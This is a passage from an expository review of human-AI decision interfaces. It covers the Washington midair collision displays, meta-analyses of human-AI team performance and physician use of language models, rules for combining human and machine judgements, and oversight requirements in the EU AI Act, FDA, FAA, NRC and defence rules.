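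A quicker response might not have been enough. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to spot an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and steer clear. Adding the 11 seconds that Allendoerfer and colleagues allow for an exchange of messages brings the total to 23.5 of the 26 seconds available. An immediate order to turn would have saved some of that time, since the pilot would not have had to find the jet first. But an earlier alert would probably have helped more than a more urgent one. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said ADS-B In, a system that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

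The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before impact. It gave no instruction to climb or descend, because the design suppresses such instructions during a descent below 900 feet to avoid nuisance alerts. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, a newer system with a lower cut-off reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%.

The altitude problem resembles the disagreement between the 737 MAX's sensors, except that no instrument was broken. The helicopter was at 278 feet on a route with a 200-foot limit. Its barometric altimeters, which infer height from air pressure, probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within permitted tolerances. Its radar altimeter, which times a radio echo from the surface, was correct. Both kinds were on the instrument panel, and the pilots had to notice any difference themselves. About four minutes before the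 collision, one pilot called out 300 feet and the other 400. The voice recorder captured no discussion of a faulty altimeter.

Changes to these displays are still mostly recommendations. The NTSB asked the FAA to make conflict alerts reflect severity, and asked the Army to describe the possible altimeter error in its manuals. In August 2025 the Army told its helicopter pilots to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude, which reduces the risk but doesn't cover an error of 100 feet. By September 2026 the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, and the FAA had not agreed to make ADS-B In compulsory. *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Army's investigation also cites altitude discrepancies and missed radio calls.

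### Limits of accident reports

Accident reports seldom count how often a display that contributed to an accident was used without harm. The NTSB came unusually close to such a count when it examined 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of the route that included the collision site and found that 260 (49%) had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Flying too high was thus common and almost always harmless, and it led to a collision only in combination with several other conditions. However, the figure covers all causes of excess altitude, so it doesn't show how often an altimeter misled a crew.

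Without such counts, a common feature can look like a cause. Both of the 737 MAX aircraft that crashed lacked a working disagreement alert. Suppose that 80% of the fleet lacked it. Two aircraft picked at random would then both lack it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), even if the alert had no effect on safety, so the coincidence would be very weak evidence that the missing alert contributed to the crashes. The argument for the alert has to rest on what investigators traced in detail, such as the repair that missed the faulty sensor.

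Hindsight makes the crucial signal look more obvious than it was. Readers now know that the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island mattered, but the operators were facing more than 100 alarms and had seen the pipe hot before. A fair account has to include everything else the crew had to attend to and what each reading usually meant. Investigators also have to infer what people believed from their speech and control movements. The NTSB could not determine how much the jet's crew knew about the helicopter, because they did not discuss it.

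Most accidents also have causes that no display could remove. Bellamy (2019) notes that the Indonesian report on Lion Air 610 lists 89 findings but no single cause. At Three Mile Island, the President's Commission found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared. The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Washington collision begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. It also includes the tower's workload and the air traffic system's dependence on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. If any of several changes could have prevented an accident, nobody can meaningfully say what percentage of it was due to the interface.

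Investigators may also disagree about whether an error should be attributed to the interface or the operator. When the findings on the Vincennes leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the crew had been blamed rather than Aegis. But a finding that the crew misread the data doesn't explain why trained people found the data easy to misread. An experiment could help explain this by giving some crews the original display and others a revised one, in the same scenario and under the same workload. Waiting to see whether the accident happens again is a poor test of the revision, because such accidents are so rare that years without one would be likely even with the original display.

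## Pooled studies and re-analyses of recorded judgements

A meta-analysis averages many studies to estimate what usually happens when people and machines decide together. In a re-analysis, researchers take judgements that people and machines have already made separately and calculate how accurate a fixed rule for combining them would have been. In pooled experiments, people with an aid do worse on average than the person or the machine alone, whichever is better, whereas fixed rules applied to recorded judgements often do better than either.

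### Better than the person, worse than the better judge

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers or the error in a predicted house price. *Hedges' g* puts the results on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread (standard deviation) of scores within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose radiologists average 80% alone and 85% with an aid, and the standard deviation in each group is 10 points. Then g is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. If the scores varied half as much, the same five-point difference would give a g of about 1, so g is a poor guide to how much a difference matters to patients.

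Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effects. On average, pairs did better than humans alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (synergy, g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over humans, as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. There was no such pattern for synergy.

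| Experiments | Pair compared with the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Task was to choose among set answers | −0.27 |
| Task was to create something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, although the results for creative tasks and for choices differ significantly. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Some kinds of explanation could still be useful, because this result averages over all of them, and links to sources had quite different effects from fluent arguments in the fact-checking experiments.

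Vaccaro and colleagues use an earlier experiment to explain why it matters whether the human or the AI performs better alone. The experiment used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks, but two of the tasks gave opposite results.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

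They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the AI raised people's accuracy more on the reviews (14 points) than on the birds (9 points). The reviews count as a failure because the pair had to beat the AI's 73% rather than the humans' 55%. Similarly, in the pooled results, the AI improved people's performance more when it was the better judge (g = 0.74) than when the human was (g = 0.46), yet when the AI was better, the pair still did worse than the AI alone.

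The reviews also left almost no room for synergy, because people who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question have very little information to add. If half the reviews were fake and the two parties' errors were independent, the formula for an ideal pair gives 73.4%, less than half a point above the AI alone. People lost four points by not following the AI, but better judgement about when to trust it could not have taken them far above the AI's own accuracy. The pooled loss therefore depends partly on which tasks researchers chose, and an organisation considering an aid needs to know how much its own operators can contribute.

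The average also comes mainly from systems in which the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision, which made up more than 95% of the total. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the task this way helps or hurts performance. About 98% of the variation among the 370 results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a weak prediction for any particular control room or clinic.

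### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents search the literature, select the experiments and extract the numbers. Its run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers and 1,955 effects, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone, by a g of 0.35. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that loss to 0.20.

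Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also measured how the AI performed alone. The rest cannot show whether involving a human improved the result.

Two features of the interaction were associated with better results. Pairs gained more over both the human alone and the better party when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. They also gained more over the human alone when the AI explained its answers, but this could happen without explanations helping people catch errors. In several of the experiments on displays, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, which raises performance whenever the AI is the better judge. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat both results as ideas for experiments.

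The automation can also introduce errors. An agent built on a different company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were equally small. The system also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which appear months or years after the models they test.

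### Whether people had a chance to learn

People who have just started using an aid cannot know when it tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people no way to learn this. They reviewed all 74 papers, counting each as one study. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and did not give participants the correct answers afterwards. Only 10 studies gave participants the correct answer after each case in at least one condition, and only three of those tracked how participants' use of the AI changed.

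The table gives their estimates of the pair's performance against the better party, with the number of effects in brackets.

| | No correct answers given | Correct answer after each case |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (272) | +0.12 (98) |
| Experiments where the AI explained itself | −0.31 (148) | +0.30 (24) |

Across all experiments, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, with the data favouring a model with an effect of feedback over one without it by only 2.4 to 1. The ratio is 21 to 1 among experiments with explanations, while feedback made no clear difference in those without them. One possible reason is that an explanation gives people something to connect with the outcome. A radiologist who learns only that the AI was wrong can lower their general trust in it, but one who also knows which shadow it relied on may learn to doubt it when it relies on similar shadows.

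The result for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effects in at most 10 studies, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Studies that give feedback may also differ from the others in their tasks or participants. Berger and colleagues added each feature from the original meta-analysis to their model in turn, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and not others, so the effect could still have another cause. On the other hand, most studies averaged early and late cases together, which would hide improvement. In three studies with data for each case, people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when the task gave them informative signals.

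Feedback alone is not enough. The people who sorted blue dots from orange ones learned the answer after every square and still moved their criterion only about half as far as they should have. In many workplaces, including breast screening, feedback is also late or incomplete. An interface could show each outcome, once it is known, beside the original human and machine answers. It could also mix in old cases with known outcomes, much as airport security mixes in test images. Nobody has yet shown that either approach would produce synergy.

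### Physicians using language models

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. Far fewer compare physicians who use a language model with physicians who don't. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) found 15, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4 and two medical systems, Google's AMIE and MedFound-DX-PA. Language models improved diagnostic accuracy by a standardized effect size (g) of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), which is small, and the effect varied a lot between studies.

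*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria and included ten studies, only two of which reported diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way. The pooled estimate from those two is that physicians with a model are right 1.59 times as often, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Two studies with combined scores for diagnosis and management showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points, but the predicted change in a new setting ranges from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also measured the model alone, physicians with the model did not always beat it.

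Pooled studies of image-reading programs report larger gains. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combines 23 studies in which clinicians' hit rate rose from 66% to 79% with AI, while their false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 13%. These changes correspond to a rise in d′ from about 1.3 to 1.9, but the paper reports that the overall difference was not statistically significant.

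The two searches on language models ended in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, and models have improved quickly since. Older averages for models working alone are even less useful now. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and PaLM 2 were right 52.1% of the time and expert physicians did better. Individual trials are more current. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports REFINe, a trial in which clinicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. The table compares it with the two GPT-4 trials described earlier. The last column shows the physicians' gain from using the model, divided by the difference between the model alone and physicians without it.

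| Trial | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | GPT-4, custom prompt | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | GPT-4, custom prompt | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| REFINe | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

The scores are not comparable between rows because REFINe counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three, while the other trials graded reasoning as well. For Everett and colleagues, the table uses the 90% in their abstract; using their mean of 87% would give shares of 58% and 83%. In every row, though, the physicians would have scored higher by submitting the model's answer. REFINe found few cases in which clinicians gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's,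 so the shortfall in that trial came mainly from correct suggestions that clinicians did not adopt, much as in the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

A larger trial shows in more detail what physicians leave out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues later added an experiment on 101 American physicians to their paper, *First, do NOHARM* (2025). Each physician wrote management plans for six patients, based on real requests that general physicians had sent to specialists. They could not use AI for two of the patients, could chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything for the last two. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for these cases. The score rewarded necessary actions and penalised inappropriate ones, with more weight where an error could do more harm.

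Physicians scored higher with AI than without, but lower than many AI systems did alone. When they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it, and their plans often omitted appropriate actions that it had suggested. Wu and colleagues recalculated the scores as if each physician had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plan. These combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's answers in the same conversations.

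This is evidence that each party had information the other had missed, but the comparison favours long plans. Most of the severe errors by AI systems in the study were omissions, which extra suggestions can only reduce. The specialists also rated only medical harm, not cost, so an extra test that a patient has to pay for might not lower a plan's score. GPT-5.4 "as used" refers to its replies to whatever the physicians typed, which may be worse than its reply to a carefully written prompt.

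### A rule in place of the operator's judgement

Researchers have developed better rules than adding every suggestion. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) used 4,800 photographs blurred by varying amounts of visual noise. People chose one of 16 labels for each picture, such as "cat" or "oven", and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs gave a probability for every label, and neither the people nor the programs had access to the other's answers.

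The two kinds of answer are hard to combine because a person gives one label and a word, while a program gives 16 numbers. The method deals with this in four steps:

1. It assumes that each party has a hidden score for every label, usually higher for the correct one. The size of the difference represents skill.
2. It lets the two parties' scores be correlated, so that a picture that confuses one may also confuse the other.
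3. It treats the program's probabilities as a direct view of its scores, and the person's label and confidence as a rough, noisy view of theirs.
4. It estimates skill, correlation and the use of the confidence scale from pictures with known answers, then calculates which label best accounts for both parties' answers to a new picture.

A simplified example without the correlation shows why confidence matters. Suppose a program gives a picture a 55% chance of being a dog and a 40% chance of being a cat, and a person answers "cat" with high confidence. In past pictures, people gave that answer for 60% of cats and 3% of dogs. The evidence for a cat is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, against 0.55 × 0.03 ≈ 0.017 for a dog, so the rule chooses "cat" at odds of about 15 to 1. If the person had instead answered "cat" with low confidence, an answer people give for 6% of cats and 5% of dogs, the rule would choose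 "dog".

The researchers tested whether a person paired with a program could beat both two people and two programs. The mixed pair did so in many conditions, even when one member was somewhat more accurate than the other, but a person paired with the weakest program did not always beat two people. The correlation between the hidden scores was about 0.4 for a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs, so combining a person with a program added more information than combining two people or two programs.

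Simpler rules can work too. The method in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) needs only the person's label, with no confidence rating, and a record of how often people give each label for each true answer. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reduces the method to a weighted sum. With two options, each party's confidence is positive for one and negative for the other. The rule multiplies each confidence by a weight learned from past cases, adds the results and picks the option that matches the sign of the total.

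They tested this on 100 summaries of neuroscience studies, each in a true version and one with altered results. Three Llama 2 language models from Meta picked the true version more accurately than the 171 neuroscientists. Adding a human judgement still improved every combination of models, but it no longer did so reliably when the researchers removed the confidence ratings. Confidence made no difference to teams with a human in the photograph task, so its value depends on the task. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the best available models because a far superior machine may leave the human nothing to add. In the formula for an ideal pair, this happens at a correlation of 0.4 when the machine's d′ is 2.5 times the human's.

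### Forty thousand diagnoses

Diagnosis is an open-ended task, unlike choosing among 16 labels. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 40,762 answers that physicians had given to 2,133 written cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. An answer could be one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

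Software converted every diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary in which synonyms share a code. Each time a diagnosis appeared on a list, the rule gave it a score of 1 divided by its rank, multiplied by the weight of the physician or model that had listed it. The rule then added up each diagnosis's scores. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot in the lung, then pneumonia, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia, heart failure, then the clot. Pneumonia scores 1/2 + 1.2 = 1.7, the clot scores 1 + 1.2/3 = 1.4, and heart failure scores 1.2/2 = 0.6. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

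Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and physician-only or model-only groups. The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians, yet adding one physician still helped. Adding even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally improved accuracy slightly.

The groups did better because their members made different mistakes. Depending on the model, 34% to 54% of its lists lacked the correct diagnosis. In 30% to 38% of those cases, a single physician listed the correct diagnosis, most often in first place. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom named the same wrong disease, so correct diagnoses got points from several members while the points for wrong ones were spread across different diseases. This advantage is specific to open questions, because two parties who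 are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer.

Zöller and colleagues regard their gain as an upper bound. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over common, simple ones, which leave less to correct. The five models are also well behind current ones. Rules do not always succeed either, as the confidence-based rules for choosing between a language model and a committee of three people showed.

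### From recorded answers to live decisions

A rule needs the human's own answer, so the interface has to collect it before showing the machine's. The answer also has to be in a form that software can compare. The diagnosis platform offered standard terms as physicians typed but also accepted free text. Exact matching found a code for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses, and a language-processing program chose the nearest code for the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, two buttons and a confidence scale would be enough. The rule also needs enough past cases with known answers to set the weights.

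Under these requirements, a physician has to spend time entering a ranked list even for cases that were never in doubt. Some information, such as a suspicion that the patient is hiding something, will not fit the form. The physician could record it in an optional comment for a colleague to read, but the rule would not use it.

Even with such an interface, operators may answer differently once their answers count towards a combined result. Physicians on the diagnosis platform worked alone, with no machine to rely on. A physician who knows that five models will also read the case may try less hard, as the fact-checkers did when the AI was confident. An operator who dislikes being outvoted could also mark every answer "high confidence", which would make the scale useless. Operators who see the machine's answers every day may adopt its patterns of judgement, so that their errors become more like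 the machine's and the estimated correlation no longer holds.

The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If the rule's answer is only advice, a physician can ignore it or give it too little weight, and the result may again be worse than that of the better party. Zöller and colleagues leave this open and call for experiments that give the combined list to the physician responsible. Making the rule's answer final avoids that problem but removes the operator's chance to notice that a case is unlike any in the record. The ScreenTrustCAD study took a middle course in live screening by leaving the decision on flagged cases to a consensus conference.

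A hospital could begin by running a rule silently on current patients and comparing its answers with later outcomes. This would show whether the weights suit the hospital's mix of cases and whether its records are good enough to use. Replacing one of the models would require new weights, because the new model may be more accurate and make different errors. A silent test does not change how physicians work, so to find out how they behave when the rule affects care, the hospital would need to randomise patients between the rule and ordinary practice.

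## What laws and standards require of the interface

Laws and engineering standards limit which of these arrangements an organisation may use. Most let a person overrule the machine, and several specify what the display must show them. The experiments help show whether people can do what these rules require.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, places strict duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, providers must design these systems and their interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

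- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk AI, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay gives the EU more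 time but doesn't fix the law's excessive demands.

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of the five safeguards. The doctors who accepted planted errors from ChatGPT had just taken a 20-hour course on AI. A warning may also make people reject more of the machine's correct answers, and Article 14 mentions only over-reliance. In most of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Lawmakers could defend this focus by saying that the article is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and rights, and that an unnoticed error usually does more harm than an ignored correct answer. That may be true when a system identifies people, but ignoring a correct cancer alert does at least as much harm as missing an error.

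A stop button is useful only if the overseer knows when to press it and can cope afterwards. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the electric trim but could not cope without it. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state is therefore at least as important as the button.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily show whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a system has a stop button. To find out whether overseers catch mistakes, testers have to show them a mix of correct and wrong outputs, then count the wrong ones they accept and the correct ones they reject. Even then, the result may not hold in daily use, where errors are rarer.

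In remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watch list, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person confirms 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones, and their errors are independent, 4% of false matches and 81% of true ones pass both checks. Losing those true matches is sensible if a false match could lead to an arrest. The second check achieves much less if the same lookalikes deceive both people, or if the interface lets the second person see the first one's answer. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, even though these include some of the settings where a false match would do the most damage.

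### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, whether a clinician can check a recommendation helps determine whether the software is a medical device at all. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its reading of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

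1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

Mammography programs fail the first condition, so they are still regulated as devices. One of the FDA's examples is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report with a suggested diagnosis. This software can be exempt from device regulation, but not if it also analyses the image.

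The fact-checking experiments give the fourth condition some support, because sources and quotations helped people check claims. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. Considering urgency makes sense because clinicians in a hurry, like the breast radiologists at the American teaching hospital, seldom investigate a disagreement.

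However, the condition concerns what the software is intended to let a clinician do. A company can meet it with a well-documented display that busy clinicians never open. Similarly, people in one fact-checking experiment seldom clicked on the links to sources. Software that meets all four conditions also avoids the FDA's oversight of devices, so the agency loses an opportunity to ask for evidence that clinicians catch the software's errors.

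The FDA will also tolerate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Its example is a program that displays one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable. If the program itself estimates those probabilities and is confidently wrong, the clinician will not see the alternative that might have raised doubt. A longer list may not solve this, though, since seeing Sonnet's three best answers did little to help the raters.

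### Control rooms, air traffic and weapons

The FAA's design standard for systems such as air traffic control displays is the *Human Factors Design Standard*, whose current edition is Ahlstrom (2016). In the 2003 edition, the FAA stated that automation should keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and set a stricter rule that failures "shall be made unambiguously obvious".

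Automation can report only the failures it can detect. The 737 MAX software treated a faulty sensor's reading as correct, and a program that overlooks a tumour likewise detects no fault. Another rule in the 2003 edition is more useful in such cases. It recommends making automated and other cues equally prominent, so that users can look for evidence against the automation before they act. The FAA was also more cautious about training than the EU's lawmakers were about awareness. It noted that early training on automation bias may stop new users from following wrong advice, but is less likely to help experts or to prevent people from missing what the automation fails to report.

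The FAA's 2003 edition recommends that nobody do pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a time, and cites the gauge-monitoring experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. People in that experiment did badly only when they had other tasks as well, so it doesn't quite support a limit on pure monitoring. The FAA also cites research on vigilance, which supports the limit better.

*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) contains a draft replacement for the standard's automation chapter. Under the draft, a decision aid should give its reasons, indicate how certain it is, and let users see the data behind its results. It should also offer any recommendation that is at least 70% reliable.

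The 70% rule needs a definition of "reliable". The alarm in the rare-fault example is right 95% of the time, but only 2% of its alarms are real, so it passes by the first measure and fails by the second. An aid that is 70% accurate also helps a skilled operator very little. If their errors were independent, the operator in the pump example would improve only from 84% to about 87% accuracy, even by using the aid ideally.

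*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) sets out what NRC staff check when they review a nuclear plant's control room. This is the fourth revision of the guideline, known as NUREG-0700, and its summary of changes lists none specific to automation. In the third revision, the NRC recommended that displays show the automation's current goals, its method, the quality of its input data and its reliability in the present situation. For example, green could mean that conditions match those the designers planned for, and red that operators can no longer rely on the automation. However, the display might still show green in a condition that nobody had planned for.

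The NRC also wants displays to show the automation together with the equipment it controls, and illustrates the reason with a leaking tank. As long as the automation can pump in enough water, the level stays normal and operators may not notice the leak. Bainbridge warned about this kind of hidden fault. An operator who can see that the pump is working unusually hard could find the leak before it outpaces the pump. Simulator studies offer little direct evidence on how much such displays help licensed crews.

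The two agencies differ on how much to automate when the stakes are high. The FAA's 2003 edition advises that automation only suggest a course of action when a task involves greater uncertainty and risk. The NRC accepts that some safety actions, such as an emergency reactor shutdown, should be automatic because operators can't perform them reliably in time. Both positions are reasonable, because engineers can define in advance when a reactor must shut down, while an air traffic controller may have several acceptable ways to separate two aircraft. The FAA also recommends that users be able to override automation unless they have too little time to decide.

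The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons sets similar requirements for the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve every attack. Operators also need evidence about the target, which information about the weapon's status cannot replace, as with the captain of the Vincennes, who most needed to see that the airliner was climbing.

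### Whether a human check improves decisions

Many of these rules are based on the assumption that decisions improve when a person can overrule the machine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight they require. A required human check can then do harm by reassuring the public about a poor algorithm and letting the agency or vendor avoid responsibility for its errors. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

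The claim that people can't oversee automated systems is too broad. The airport screeners rejected most of the aid's wrong alarms, and the endoscopists in the bowel study usually kept a correct answer when the aid was wrong. But both groups could examine an image themselves, and many overseers have nothing comparable to check, so Green is right to demand evidence.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 JAMA essay in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue, more radically, that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse. They cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Their explanation is that experts tend to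 override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that physicians lose skill as they use AI more.

The essay also compares medicine with chess, where AI alone had surpassed the best human-AI teams by 2017. The comparison shows that a person's contribution can disappear quickly. But unlike a chess program, which has complete information about the board, a medical AI may lack information that the patient hasn't mentioned. Nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). In 159 simulated consultations, for example, Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%.

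One exception is a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for patients whose physicians adjusted it. This is good evidence for automating a narrow task with regular measurements, though some of the gain may come from more frequent adjustments rather than better judgement. Emanuel and colleagues exclude radiology from their argument because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there. Two of the four have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the AI clinic company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

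In an editorial described in Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), the Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. They suggest giving the AI and the radiologist separate roles, in one of three ways. The AI can gather the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the images, the radiologist can interpret the images before the AI drafts the report, or the AI can handle routine cases alone and pass difficult ones to a radiologist.

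Separate roles avoid the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, and fact-checking worked well when the AI decided the cases it was confident about. But when roles are separate, nobody gives a second opinion. German breast screening, for example, would lose its safety net if roles were strictly separate. Rajpurkar and Topol recommend pilot programmes and expect hospitals to mix the three approaches, for example by letting AI review trauma X-rays overnight.

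Medical associations want physicians to keep the decision. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision-making. One good reason is that a patient needs someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. The 2003 edition of the FAA's standard keeps the user in command partly because the user is ultimately responsible for the task. But responsibility is a poor reason to give someone control if they cannot judge the machine's answer. A hospital or manufacturer could instead accept liability for decisions the AI makes alone, although American rules on liability and payment still assume that a clinician is supervising.

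The associations' position is strongest in cases that fall outside the machine's data. Cardosi and colleagues warn that a decision aid often lacks information the user would consider, such as the weather, and that users who don't know this may trust it too much. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge recent studies in which physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features. A physician may also know that a patient can't afford a drug or is hiding how much they drink. To help test how much this knowledge improves decisions, an interface could have physicians who overrule the AI record any fact it didn't have. The hospital could then check whether those decisions turned out better than overrides in which the physician had only interpreted the same facts differently.
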